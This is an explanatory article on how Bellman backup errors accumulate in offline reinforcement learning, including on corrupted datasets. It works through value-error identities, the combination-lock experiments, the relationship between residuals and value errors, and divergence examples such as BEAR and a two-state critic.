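# How Bellman backups accumulate errors in offline reinforcement learning on corrupted data, and what learning curves reveal about it

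## Offline learning, Bellman backups and corrupted data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to choose actions that earn it reward over time. Usually the agent learns by acting, observing what follows and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent cannot try actions during training. It has to learn to act well from a fixed dataset of experience that people or some other controller produced earlier. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of medicine, where hospitals hold long histories of treatment but letting a half-trained program treat patients would be far too dangerous.

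Records contain mistakes, though, because sensors drift, people mislabel things, and files lose their order. When researchers train offline agents on deliberately corrupted data, some agents' test scores rise for a while and then fall a long way, even though the dataset never changes. One explanation is the Bellman backup, the update rule most offline agents use to learn what an action is worth. The rule bases each estimate on another, so a mistake about one situation can spread to the situations that lead to it.

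### States, rewards and values

A small robot that carries parcels along a corridor to a loading dock can serve as an example. Its state, s, is its position, speed and battery charge at one moment. An action, a, is a command to the motors. After each action the robot receives a reward, r, a number its designers set to express what they want. They might give −1 for every ordinary step, to account for time and electricity, and +10 for the step that reaches the dock. The robot is then in a next state, s′. One record of the form (s, a, r, s′) is a transition, and the robot's log is a large collection of transitions. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing actions. Formally, it gives each action a probability in each state.

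The return is the sum of rewards from some moment onwards, with later rewards counting for less. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot three steps from the dock has a return of −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. Discounting also limits how far ahead the agent effectively looks, to a horizon of about 1/(1−γ) steps, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

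V(s) is the average return that follows state s under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the average return when the agent takes action a in s and follows the policy from then on. An agent with the correct Q for the best policy can act optimally without a model of its environment, by taking the action with the highest Q in each state. In practice, the agent has only a learned estimate of Q, usually a neural network. Researchers call this estimate the Q-function or the critic.

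### The Bellman backup

The return from now on equals the reward now plus the discounted return from the next state. True values therefore obey the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)],

where E stands for the average over the next states that might follow. The Bellman backup turns this equation into an instruction: compute the right-hand side with the current estimates, and move the left-hand side towards the result. *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the formal definition, with an average over both the next state and the policy's action there. A logged transition holds just one next state, so a learning algorithm uses that one as a sample:

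Q target = r + γ · V(s′)

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α · (Q target − old Q(s, a))

Here α is a small step size. Algorithms differ in what they use for V(s′). *A Tutorial* (2025) uses the highest Q over all actions in the next state, the natural choice for an agent seeking the best policy. Other methods use the Q of the action the current policy would choose. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimates V only from actions in the dataset, and its policy then imitates the better ones.

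Suppose the robot stands two steps from the dock and the critic's estimate for "forward" is 5. The log contains a transition with reward −1 and a next state beside the dock, where the estimated value is 10. The Q target is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. The gap of 3 between the estimate and the target is the Bellman residual, or TD error. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves from 5 to 5.3, and further passes over the same record bring it to 8, the correct value.

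If the critic instead wrongly values the state beside the dock at 20, the target becomes 17, and the estimate settles at 17 just as smoothly. The residual ends at zero, but the value error, the gap between the estimate and the true value, is 9. Anyone with the log can compute the residual, but computing the value error requires the true value, which the log usually does not contain.

Using one's own estimates as part of the training target is called bootstrapping. Despite this risk, it has a large advantage, because it lets the agent learn from single transitions and so join pieces of different journeys. If one log shows the way from A to B and another the way from B to C, backups can carry the value of C through B to A even though no log covers the whole route. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) call this stitching in *D4RL*, a collection of datasets and test tasks for offline learning.

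Learning the values takes many backups because each one carries information back only one step. The +10 first affects the value of the state beside the dock, then that of its neighbour, and so on down the corridor. If the agent keeps a separate table entry for every state and action and uses exact averages, this repetition is safe because every full round of backups multiplies the largest value error by at most γ, so the estimates converge on the true values. At γ = 0.99, it can take about 460 rounds to shrink an error to one per cent of its initial size.

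A neural network learns in much smaller steps, and the guarantee does not apply to it. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) trained each agent for three million updates, using 256 transitions per update. On a dataset of a million transitions, that would mean using each one several hundred times.

A network's estimates also all share the same weights, so an update that improves Q for one state and action can worsen it for others. *Bridging the Gap Between Target Networks and Functional Regularization* (2021) points out that these may include the estimates that serve as targets. The usual remedy is a target network, a second copy of the critic that supplies the values for the targets and changes more slowly. Some implementations refresh the copy every thousand updates or so. Yang and colleagues instead moved it 0.5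 per cent of the way towards the live network at each update. A target network delays the return of errors to the targets but does not prevent it, because the copy eventually takes on whatever the live network has learned.

### Learning without a second try

An online agent gathers new experience as it trains. If its critic gives a high value to driving at full speed through a swing door, the agent will try this, hit the door and receive a poor reward. The next backups use that reward to lower the value.

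In offline learning, the robot cannot test its estimate by driving at the door. If the log contains no such attempt, the inflated value stays, and it can enter the targets for every state from which the robot might reach the door. Levine and colleagues add that the agent tends to favour actions with inflated values, because it adjusts its policy towards whatever the critic rates highest. They describe the errors as accumulating over training iterations, and experiments on undamaged data have measured this effect.

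Collecting data online does not always correct value errors. Robohub's *Does on-policy data collection fix errors in off-policy reinforcement learning?* (2020) gives an example with a tree of seven states, in which the leaf states rarely appear in training and share parameters with other states. Their values stay wrong, so the states above them get wrong targets, however closely the critic fits those targets. An offline agent lacks even this unreliable means of correction. Corrupted data make the problem worse, because the fixed dataset is the agent's only source of information and part of it is false, so further training on it reinforces the errors.

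### Four entries, four kinds of corruption

A transition consists of a state, an action, a reward and a next state, and Yang and colleagues corrupted each separately. In the random version, they picked a share of the transitions and added noise to the state, action or next state, shifting each coordinate by up to a set multiple of its standard deviation in the dataset. They replaced rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30 at the standard noise scale, because offline algorithms had proved largely robust to small reward noise. In the adversarial version, they shifted states, actions or next states, within the same limits, towards whatever a critic trained beforehand on clean data rated lowest, and they flipped the sign of rewards.

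In the robot's log, a faulty position sensor would corrupt the state, for example by recording the robot two metres from where it stood. The backup would still compute a good target but assign it to the wrong state. Similarly, if the log lists "turn left" when the motors drove forward, the action is corrupted, and the backup assigns the target to a manoeuvre the robot didn't make. Either fault also misleads a method that imitates the recorded actions, even if that method learns no values.

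A false reward makes the target itself wrong. If a clerk marks an ordinary step as a completed delivery, the reward changes from −1 to +10, and the target in the earlier example rises from 8 to 19. The error of 11 equals the difference between the false and true rewards, and it is the same every time the record is used.

A false next state also spoils the target, through the critic's value estimate. Suppose the position file's clock runs ahead of the command file's, so the log pairs each command with a position from another moment. In one record, "forward" now takes the robot to a spot well back down the corridor, where the critic's estimated value is 2. The target drops from 8 to −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8. The size of the error depends on the critic's estimate for a place the robot did not go to, so it changes as that estimate changes during training. Researchers call this dynamics corruption because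 the record is wrong about how the environment responds to an action. The corruption affects only the log, and Yang and colleagues test their agents in the clean environment.

Whether there are four kinds of corruption or three depends on how the data is stored. In an unbroken log of a trajectory, the next state of one step is also the state of the following step, so damage to one affects both. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024) works with whole trajectories and therefore counts only states, actions and rewards. Yang and colleagues justify counting next states separately because programs that learn by backups commonly load separate four-part records into memory, where a fault in storage or transmission, or an intruder, can alter any entry on its own. They leave the case where states and next states are linked to future work. They also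 corrupt records at random, whereas a misaligned clock would corrupt a whole stretch of the log in the same way, so their benchmark models that fault only loosely.

*Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (2024) later used the same four kinds of corruption and also mixed them, drawing a new random set of transitions for each entry. Mixing therefore damages a larger share of the dataset than the stated rate. At a rate of 20 per cent, four independent draws leave about 59 per cent of the transitions with at least one false entry.

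### What a learning curve plots

To draw a learning curve, researchers periodically run the current policy in test episodes during training and plot its average return against the number of training steps. Yang and colleagues ran ten episodes of at most 1,000 steps at each evaluation and averaged the results over four training runs with different random seeds. A performance collapse is a large and lasting fall in this curve after a rise.

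Returns in different tasks come on different scales, so most papers report the normalized score that D4RL introduced:

100 × (average return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return)

A random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100, though an agent can score below 0 or above 100. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reference returns of −280.18 and 12,135, so an agent that averages 5,000 scores 42.5. This formula uses undiscounted returns, whereas the critic estimates discounted ones.

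Drawing a learning curve requires somewhere to run test episodes, and researchers use simulators. Fu and colleagues chose them for D4RL because trials on real systems are hard to standardize, and because methods that estimate a new policy's return from old logs were, in 2020, "not yet reliable enough". They cite a 2017 competition on placing advertisements in which, despite an enormous dataset, the top entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline. A hospital or warehouse that has only logs may be unable to draw the curve, and therefore unable to anticipate a collapse or stop training at the peak. It can still monitor the Bellman residual, but in the robot example the residual fell to zero while the value was off by 9.

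Even with a simulator, the learning curve measures the critic's errors only indirectly. It records how well the agent behaves, which depends more on how the critic ranks the actions than on whether its values are accurate. If the critic overrates every action by 50, the robot's choices and its curve don't change, but a small error that reverses the order of two actions at a narrow doorway can ruin every delivery. A curve that rises and then falls on corrupted data therefore doesn't show on its own whether errors are building up through the backup. The policy might instead be imitating false actions, with the backup playing no part, or the critic might be overrating untried actions just as it would have on clean data. Yang and colleagues, who published the curves that prompted this question, only postulate that the backup is responsible.

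## A chain of states with known values: how small errors add up

A task with known values can show directly whether errors build up through the backup. The simplest such task is a chain. The policy always takes the same action in a given state, that action always leads to the same next state, and the episode ends after H steps. Researchers can calculate the true value of every state by working backwards from the end, then compare the critic's estimates with those values.

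### From residuals to value errors

Number the states from s_0 to s_H. At step t, let r_t be the reward, Q_t the critic's estimate for the policy's action, and q_t the true value of that action. The true values satisfy the Bellman equation exactly:

q_t = r_t + γ · q_{t+1}

The critic's estimates usually miss it by some amount, which is the Bellman residual e_t:

Q_t = r_t + γ · Q_{t+1} + e_t

Subtracting the first equation from the second cancels the reward. Writing ε_t for the value error, Q_t − q_t, leaves

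ε_t = e_t + γ · ε_{t+1}

The value error at one step is therefore the residual at that step plus the discounted value error at the next step. The next value error breaks down in the same way, into e_{t+1} + γ · ε_{t+2}, and so on to the end of the chain, where the value is zero by definition and the critic makes no error. Substituting each line into the one before gives

ε_t = e_t + γ · e_{t+1} + γ² · e_{t+2} + … + γ^(H−t−1) · e_{H−1}

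The value error at a state is thus the discounted sum of the residuals from that state to the end of the chain. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) derive the undiscounted version, a plain sum, in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* and give the discounted form in an appendix.

In the corridor robot example, suppose γ = 0.9 as before and each of the critic's estimates for "forward" is 0.5 above its target.

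| Steps to the dock | True value | Q target | Estimate | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 8.45 | 8.95 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 7.06 | 7.56 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 4.58 | 5.80 | 6.30 | 1.72 |

Every residual here is 0.5, but the value error more than triples within four steps, and in a longer corridor it would approach 5. If the residuals alternated between +0.5 and −0.5, the value error would never exceed 0.5.

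The identity is only algebra, so it holds for any critic at any point in training, including one trained without backups. It therefore can't show on its own that the backup causes large value errors. It does show that backups push each residual towards zero separately, without directly limiting the sum.

The residuals in the identity also have to use the true reward and next state, not the corrupted log's. In the earlier example of the falsely recorded delivery, a critic that fits the record perfectly has a residual of 0 using the log and 11 using the true outcome, and the sum includes the 11. In general, the true residual equals the residual computed from the log plus the error that corruption added to the target.

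### Random residuals and constant ones

How large the sum becomes depends mostly on whether the residuals share a sign. Suppose first that they are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The variances of independent numbers add, and a residual k steps ahead contributes γ^(2k) · σ², because discounting multiplies it by γ^k before squaring. With n steps left, the variance of the value error is

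σ² · (1 − γ^(2n)) / (1 − γ²)

Without discounting, the variance of the value error is nσ², so the typical error is σ√n. A chain four times as long only doubles the typical error, because positive and negative residuals mostly cancel.

Now suppose that every residual equals the same number b. Nothing cancels, and the value error is

b · (1 − γ^n) / (1 − γ)

or nb without discounting. This grows in proportion to the length of the chain. The next table gives both results as multiples of the size of a single residual.

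| Steps left | Random, γ = 1 | Random, γ = 0.99 | Constant, γ = 1 | Constant, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 10 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.6 | 100 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 7.1 | 1,000 | 100 |

Discounting limits the accumulated error in both cases. The limit for random residuals is 1/√(1−γ²) times their typical size, or about 7.1 times at γ = 0.99. For constant residuals it is 1/(1−γ) times their size, or 100 times. Two critics with the same training loss, the mean squared residual, could therefore differ fourteenfold in value error. For example, residuals of size 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, but the value error far from the end of the chain is about 0.7 if their signs are random and 10 if they all agree.

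Song, Park and Lee (2026), in *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning*, derive the first ceiling differently. They consider rounds of backups that each update every state, with fresh zero-mean noise of variance at most σ² in every round. Each round multiplies the expected squared error by at most γ² and adds at most σ², so it levels off at no more than σ²/(1−γ²). Their proof treats the backup as linear, but a backup that takes the highest Q in the next state is nonlinear.

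They also added noise to the targets in a small gridworld and found the largest errors in the states far from the goal. Noise may not explain all of that pattern. They mapped the errors after 1, 3, 10 and 100 updates, and ten one-step backups can carry the goal's reward only ten squares, so states farther away would still have wrong values at that point even without noise.

Their model also differs from corrupted data in that its noise takes a new value at every update, so a small step size averages much of it away. The error from a false entry in a fixed dataset does not average away, because the entry never changes.

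### A worked example with noisy rewards

The random reward corruption that Yang and colleagues used is a convenient test case for these formulas. The figures below are an illustrative calculation, not a published result.

Suppose corruption replaces 30 per cent of the rewards with random numbers drawn uniformly between −30 and 30, which have a variance of 60²/12 = 300. As a first approximation, we can treat these numbers as noise added to the true rewards, with no noise on the other 70 per cent of records. The noise then has a variance of 0.3 × 300 = 90 per step and a standard deviation of about 9.5.

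If each state on the chain appears in the log once and the critic fits every record exactly, the training loss is zero and the true residuals equal the noise. At γ = 0.99, the typical value error far from the end is then 9.5 × 7.1, or about 67.

Whether an error of 67 is large depends on the task. In HalfCheetah, the expert reference return is 12,135, or about 12 points per step over 1,000 steps, which corresponds to a discounted value of around 1,200. An error of 67 is less than 6 per cent of that, but it could still reverse the order of two actions whose true values differ by a few points. If both actions lead to the same next state, however, they share all of the error from later steps, and only the noise in their own two records can reorder them.

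Repeated visits shrink the random part of the error. If the log contains 100 independent records of every step, a critic that minimizes the squared residual converges to their average. The standard deviation of the noise drops from 9.5 to 0.95, and the value error falls from 67 to 6.7. With 10,000 records of each step, the value error would be 0.67.

Besides adding noise, replacement biases the rewards. It replaces the true reward in 30 per cent of the records with numbers that average zero, so the average recorded reward is 70 per cent of the true one, a bias of −0.3 times the reward. For an expert-level HalfCheetah agent, the bias is −3.6 per step and about −360 in value. This is more than five times the random error from single visits, and extra records do not reduce it.

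This bias is fairly harmless because it shrinks the value of every action by the same 30 per cent, which leaves their ranking unchanged. A much smaller bias can do far more damage if it affects only some actions. If a faulty scanner adds one point to every reward along one corridor, for example, the value of staying in that corridor rises by up to 100 at γ = 0.99. More data from the same scanner would only make the critic more certain to learn the wrong route.

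Real robot logs rarely contain the same state twice, so a critic has few exact repeats to average over. A neural network still averages somewhat over similar states, because they share its weights. How much it averages rather than fitting individual records depends on the network, the data and the length of training, and the formulas do not determine it.

### The combination lock

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, measured how errors build up in a trained network. They built a much simpler task to study one suspected reason why several offline algorithms stopped improving on long simulated robotics tasks, even with a billion transitions.

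The task is a combination lock with H states in a row and two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one returns it to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the last state, where the episode ends. Park and colleagues used no discounting, so the true value of a correct action is minus the number of steps remaining.

The order of the states and the correct actions were chosen at random and kept the same in all runs. The network receives each state as a binary code, which is 12 digits long when H is 4,096. The code doesn't indicate the state's position or the correct action, so the critic has to learn the answer for each state separately.

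The dataset for one-step learning covers all 2H state-action pairs evenly and contains no false entries. If errors build up here, the cause can't be corruption or overestimating the value of untried actions.

The experiment on this task used a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns by backups that use the highest Q-value in the next state. It compared the standard one-step version with a 64-step version that adds up 64 recorded rewards before using an estimate. On a lock of 4,096 states, the one-step version needs about 4,096 successive backups to carry value from the end to the start, while the 64-step version needs 64. Each version was trained on a dataset suited to it for five million updates, at horizons from 256 to 4,096.

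As the lock grew longer, the success rate of the one-step version fell faster. Park and colleagues also measured the TD error over the last million updates and the value error at the end of training. The two versions had similar TD errors, but the one-step version had much larger value errors. Within an episode, its value errors grew with distance from the end, as the identity implies when residuals don't cancel.

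The identity also explains how value errors can differ so much when TD errors are similar. Each TD error in the 64-step version covers 64 steps, so a chain of 4,096 steps has only 64 of them, compared with 4,096 in the one-step version. If the TD errors were the same size in both versions, the one-step version's value error would be 8 times as large if their signs were random and 64 times as large if their signs were all the same.

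The fall in the success rate is harder to explain. To open the lock, the agent must choose correctly in every state. If it keeps choosing wrongly in even one state, it fails, because each mistake sends it back to the start and it repeats the mistake when it reaches that state again. Large value errors near the start could make such mistakes likely, because the actions there differ so little in value that the wrong one at the first state wastes only one step.

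But both actions inherit their value from the same chain, and most of the inherited error cancels when the agent compares them. At position i, the true values of the two actions differ by i + 1: the i steps the agent would have to repeat, and the one it wasted. The critic's version of this gap is

i + 1 − (the residuals of the correct actions before position i) − (the residual of the wrong action at i)

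This expression does not include residuals from later states. If every residual were 0.1, the critic's value estimate at the start of a 4,096-step lock would be off by about 410 points, but the agent would still pick the correct action in every state. The agent can choose wrongly at a position only if the residuals in this expression average at least 1 there, which is the reward for one step.

So the experiment provides good evidence that value errors accumulate along the chain, and weaker evidence that this accumulation stops the agent. A critic that fails the lock must have fitted at least some of its backups badly, even if the average TD error over the dataset looks small. In other tasks the two actions may lead to parts of the environment with little in common, so the inherited errors would not cancel and accumulation could do more harm than in the lock.

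Park and colleagues then tried to fix the one-step version by changing its settings. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target networks improved the success rate and the value error only slightly or not at all. Lack of capacity is not an obvious explanation, since their default network had about half a million weights to represent 8,192 values at the longest horizon. A slower target network also delays the spread of correct values down the chain.

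They acknowledge that a much larger network with a very low learning rate might still succeed. A table with one entry for each state and action would certainly succeed, because repeated backups on this dataset converge to the exact values. The errors that accumulate in the lock therefore come from combining backups with a neural network and a limited number of updates. The 64-step version did far better with the default network, which suggests that shortening the chain of backups helps more than tuning.

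### Testing the square-root law

Xu and colleagues turned the random case into a prediction. They assume that residuals have mean zero, are at most weakly correlated from step to step, and have the same statistics whatever the length of the chain. Without discounting, the typical value error at the start should then be roughly

√(H × training loss)

They ran a version of the same combination lock at horizons of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096. After a million updates, they computed the root-mean-square value error over all states and both actions. (They also corrupted some of the recorded action sequences, which harmed multi-step learning but not the one-step version.)

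On clean data, the value error of one-step learning grew by three orders of magnitude between the shortest lock and the longest. The square-root law gives a factor of √8, or about 2.8, for a chain eight times as long. Even constant residuals of a fixed size would give only a factor of 8.

Because the identity holds, the residuals themselves must have grown with the horizon. A thousandfold increase would require residuals about 350 times larger on the longest lock if their signs were random, and 125 times larger if their signs were all the same. Xu and colleagues regard the result as support for their analysis. It does support the claim that one-step errors get worse with the horizon, but most of the increase must come from something other than the accumulation the law describes.

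Their appendix lists several conditions under which the law fails. Residuals that tend to alternate in sign cancel more thoroughly, so the value error grows more slowly than the square root. Residuals with a common sign add up in full. Xu and colleagues give the example of a critic whose estimates shrink towards zero, which makes every estimate too high when all rewards are negative, as in the lock. While the shrinkage is slight, the residual is larger where the true value is further from zero, so the total would grow roughly with the square of the horizon, a factor of 64, which is still far short of a thousand.

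According to the appendix, errors accumulate only if the residuals persist. In a fully converged table, the residuals are all zero. Xu and colleagues name three reasons they persist in practice: the network's limited ability to fit the values, unfinished training, and the delay that the target network introduces.

The last two could matter a great deal on the longest lock. For their main experiments, Xu and colleagues list a target network that moves 0.5 per cent of the way towards the live network at each update, so it takes about 200 updates to pass on most of a change. If they used the same rate for the lock, where training stopped after a million updates, correct values would need about 100,000 updates to travel 512 steps and about 820,000 to travel 4,096, even if the live network matched its targets instantly.

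The error of a critic in that position comes more from unfinished learning than from many small errors adding up. A critic that returned zero for everything would have a root-mean-square error of about 3,300 on the longest lock. So a thousandfold rise in error, from 3 on the short lock to 3,000 on the long one, would mean that the critic had nearly mastered the short lock but learned almost nothing about the long one.

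This objection applies less to Park and colleagues' runs. They used the same rate for the target network but trained for five million updates, about six times as many as the values would need to cross the longest lock. Their finding that TD errors were similar while value errors differed greatly is therefore better evidence that errors accumulate. Xu and colleagues' thousandfold increase is a poor guide to how fast the accumulated error grows.

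### What the training loss leaves out

Outside such toy tasks, people who train agents usually have only the residuals to judge value errors by. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) examines how much residuals reveal about these errors. It proves a version of the identity for stochastic environments, in which the value error equals 1/(1−γ) times the average residual over the states and actions that follow, weighted by how soon and how often they occur.

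The size of the residuals alone is therefore a poor measure of value error. If a critic overrates every value by 1, the two sides of the Bellman equation rise by 1 and γ, so at γ = 0.99 the residual is only 0.01. If it errs by 1 in a random direction at each state, the average absolute residual is about 1. A critic that overrates every value by 100 also has a residual of 1. Fujimoto and colleagues show that an average absolute residual of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

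They also found large gaps of this kind in trained networks. In one experiment, they recorded a single run of 1,000 transitions by an expert policy in HalfCheetah, which gave them a dataset with every relevant transition and no false data. They then trained critics on it with three methods. Bellman residual minimization adjusts the estimates on both sides of the Bellman equation to make the residuals as small as possible. Fitted Q-evaluation uses ordinary backups with a target network. Monte Carlo learning fits the returns that followed each step, without bootstrapping.

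| Method | Mean absolute residual | Mean absolute value error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman residual minimization | 0.41 | 23.39 | 56.93 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.76 | 8.89 | 11.72 |
| Monte Carlo | 2.76 | 2.75 | 1.00 |

The method with the smallest residuals had the largest value errors. Monte Carlo learning had an advantage because it trained directly on the observed returns, which are the true values in a deterministic task. The difference between the other two methods is more informative because both relied on the Bellman equation.

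The ratios also help distinguish random residuals from biased ones. With γ = 0.99, independent residuals should give a ratio of about 7 at most. The ratio was higher than this for fitted Q-evaluation and much higher for Bellman residual minimization. This suggests that neighbouring residuals tended to share a sign, although a few very large residuals could also raise the ratio. Fujimoto and colleagues plotted the value errors along the run and found clusters of similar size and direction for both methods. The constant-bias case may therefore describe real critics better than the random one.

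Missing data widens the gap further. With a million transitions from the expert in HalfCheetah, Bellman residual minimization reached a mean squared residual of 0.96 and a value error of 3 per cent of the average true value. With data from a much noisier version of the expert, the mean squared residual fell to 0.09, but the value error rose to 50 per cent. Fitted Q-evaluation had a mean squared residual of 144 on the same noisy data, but a value error of only 25 per cent. The noisy data lacked many of the transitions that the expert would produce, so a critic can make the residuals vanish by adjusting estimates that the data does not constrain, as in the earlier example of the robot beside the dock.

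The residual can still be useful. Fujimoto and colleagues found a strong correlation between residuals and value errors when they compared critics trained by the same method on the expert's own data. In *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, Zitovsky et al. (2022) argue that residuals can help in choosing among offline agents, and that earlier attempts failed because researchers estimated the residuals badly. They propose a better estimate and report good results on Atari datasets.

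Corrupted records also create a problem that calculating the training loss more carefully cannot fix. Because the targets themselves are wrong, the critic with the lower loss can have the larger value error. In the example with noisy rewards, the critic that fitted every record had a training loss of zero and a value error of 67. A critic that averaged over 100 records of each step would have a loss of about 89 and a random value error of 6.7.

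An agent's scores could rise and then collapse if its network learned something close to the averages first and the individual records only later. By the same numbers, its value error would then grow tenfold while its training loss fell towards zero. The backup would enlarge the errors but would not explain their timing, because once values have travelled the length of the chain, it enlarges errors by the same factor of 7.1 before and after the collapse. The change would come from the network fitting false records more closely.

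## Q-learning on a fixed, uncorrupted dataset: when errors feed on themselves

An agent can fail even when every record in its dataset is accurate. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*. They trained soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that normally gathers its own experience, on fixed sets of expert transitions in HalfCheetah. None of the agents learned the task. Their returns were negative, while the critic's estimates were positive and so large that the plot needed a logarithmic scale.

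*Data-driven deep reinforcement learning* (Kumar, 2019), a blog post about the same experiment, describes the individual curves. The agent trained on 100,000 transitions failed just as the one trained on 10,000 did, with test return falling during training. This resembles overfitting, but more data usually reduces overfitting. In two of the runs the values grew without limit, and in another they settled at the wrong level. The agents' final returns were well below the average return in their training data.

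### Actions missing from the log

SAC's Q targets use the critic's estimate for the action that its current policy would choose in the next state. An expert's log often lacks that action, so it contains no data to correct the estimate. Kumar and colleagues call such actions out-of-distribution actions, and the error they introduce into the targets bootstrapping error.

Choosing the action with the highest estimate makes this error worse. Suppose the robot stands at a junction where ten actions all have a true value of 5, and the critic's estimates scatter around 5 with independent errors of standard deviation 1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest is typically about 6.5. A backup that uses the highest estimate therefore overestimates the next state's value by about 1.5. If the same happens in every state, the overestimate approaches about 150 at γ = 0.99.

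Kumar and colleagues describe the accumulation with an inequality. Let ζ_k be the absolute gap between the critic's estimate after round k and the optimal value, and let δ_k be the critic's error in fitting its target in that round. Then

ζ_k(s, a) ≤ δ_k(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of E[ζ_{k−1}(s′, a′)]

This resembles the sum of residuals along a chain, but it runs over rounds of training and follows the worst action at each step. Training directly reduces δ only for the logged actions, not the missing ones.

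If missing actions cause the errors, training on a dataset with a wide range of actions should be safer. Kumar and colleagues compared three datasets of a million transitions each, collected by a random policy, a half-trained policy and a near-optimal policy. TD3, an ordinary actor-critic algorithm with no protection against missing actions, often did well on the random data and failed on the near-optimal data. This supports their explanation, although an agent trained on random data may also have less performance to lose.

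### Restricting the backup

Their remedy, bootstrapping error accumulation reduction (BEAR), limits the policy to actions that have a reasonable probability in the data but leaves it free to choose among them. An earlier method, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), also keeps the policy close to the probabilities in the data, which can be too strict. Kumar gives the example of a line of states where the data policy goes the wrong way 90 per cent of the time. On a long line, a policy that must match those probabilities will almost never reach the goal, while one that only has to avoid actions missing from the data can go the right way every time.

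The data policy's probabilities are unknown, so BEAR draws a few actions from its own policy and a few from a model of the data, and limits the distance between the two sets. With so few samples, the distance measure depends more on which actions occur than on how often they occur. BEAR also trains several critics and uses the lowest of their estimates to improve the policy.

Kumar and colleagues bound the average gap between the learned policy's value and the optimal value, after many rounds, by

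γ/(1−γ)² · [C · δ + (1−γ)/γ · α]

Here δ is the fitting error for the permitted actions, C measures how far the permitted policies can move from the states in the data, and α is the value lost by excluding better actions. Permitting more actions lowers α but raises C. At γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies C · δ by 9,900 and α by 100. The bound is therefore too loose to predict scores, but it still shows why a small fitting error on unfamiliar actions could hurt performance more than a moderately strict limit on the policy.

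Averaged over five seeds, BEAR beat TD3 and BCQ by large margins on data from half-trained policies, and it matched the near-optimal policy when trained on that policy's data. When Kumar and colleagues replaced BEAR's distance measure with one that compares probabilities, the values tended to diverge in two of the three environments they show. BEAR's own performance still sometimes declined in long runs, and they suggested developing a rule for stopping early. BEAR limits actions only approximately, so some bootstrapping error may have remained. But errors can also compound without any choice between actions.

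### Two states and one transition

If δ never exceeds a fixed number, the inequality limits the value error to that number divided by 1 − γ, which is 100 times the number at γ = 0.99. Estimates can therefore grow without bound, as they did in two of the SAC runs, only if δ keeps growing too.

An exact backup multiplies the largest value error by at most γ. Fitting a critic with shared weights to the resulting targets can then enlarge errors in states that the data covers poorly. If fitting enlarges errors by more than the backup shrinks them, the combined update increases the error.

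The smallest example has two states and a critic with a single weight, w. The states have features 1 and 2, so the critic estimates their values as w and 2w. The dataset contains one transition, from the first state to the second, with a reward of 0. Each state has only one action, and no reward ever follows, so both true values are 0. The critic can represent them exactly with w = 0.

The Q target for the first state is γ · 2w. An update with step size α gives

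new w = w + α · (2γw − w) = w · (1 + α(2γ − 1))

The weight grows at every update if γ exceeds 0.5. With γ = 0.99, α = 0.1 and w = 1, the estimates are 1 and 2, the target is 1.98 and the residual is 0.98. The update raises w to 1.098. This raises the first estimate by 0.098, but it also raises the second by 0.196 and therefore the target by 0.194. The update was meant to shrink the residual, but the residual grows from 0.98 to 1.076. After 100 updates, w is about 11,500.

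The record in this dataset is accurate, and the backup involves no choice between actions. The dataset just lacks a record of what follows the second state. Suppose we add one in which the episode ends there with a reward of 0. Each update on this second record lowers w by 4αw, and w shrinks towards zero as long as at least about a fifth of the updates use the second record.

With a target network that moves at Yang and colleagues' rate of 0.5 per cent per update, w still grows tenfold about every 500 updates. A negative weight grows more negative in the same way, and downward divergence also occurs with corrupted next states.

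Errors can therefore accumulate in two ways. Along a trajectory, each state's value estimate includes errors from the states after it, and discounting limits the total error if the residuals stay bounded. Over training, each update can enlarge the target for the next one, in which case the total error has no limit. Only the second occurs in the example, because its trajectory is one step long.

### Evaluating a fixed policy

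Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, looked for this feedback in six standard control tasks. Their critic only estimated the value of a fixed policy, so the backup never took a maximum over actions. To make the critic's task easier, they first trained an agent online, kept its final policy as the one to evaluate, and used the last hidden layer of its value network as fixed features. The critic then only had to find the right weights for features that had already been used to represent that policy's values.

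Each round of fitted Q-iteration, one of their methods, finds the weights that best fit the current targets, then uses those weights to compute new targets. Wang and colleagues show that each round multiplies the existing error in the weights by γL, where the matrix L depends on the features in the data and those of the next states. In the two-state example L is 2, so at γ = 0.99 each round multiplies the error by 1.98.

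The error provably stays under control, given enough data, in two cases. In the first, backing up any set of values that the critic can represent gives another set that it can represent. The two-state critic fails this condition if the episode ends after the second state, because the backed-up values are then 2γw and 0, and no single weight produces both unless w is 0.

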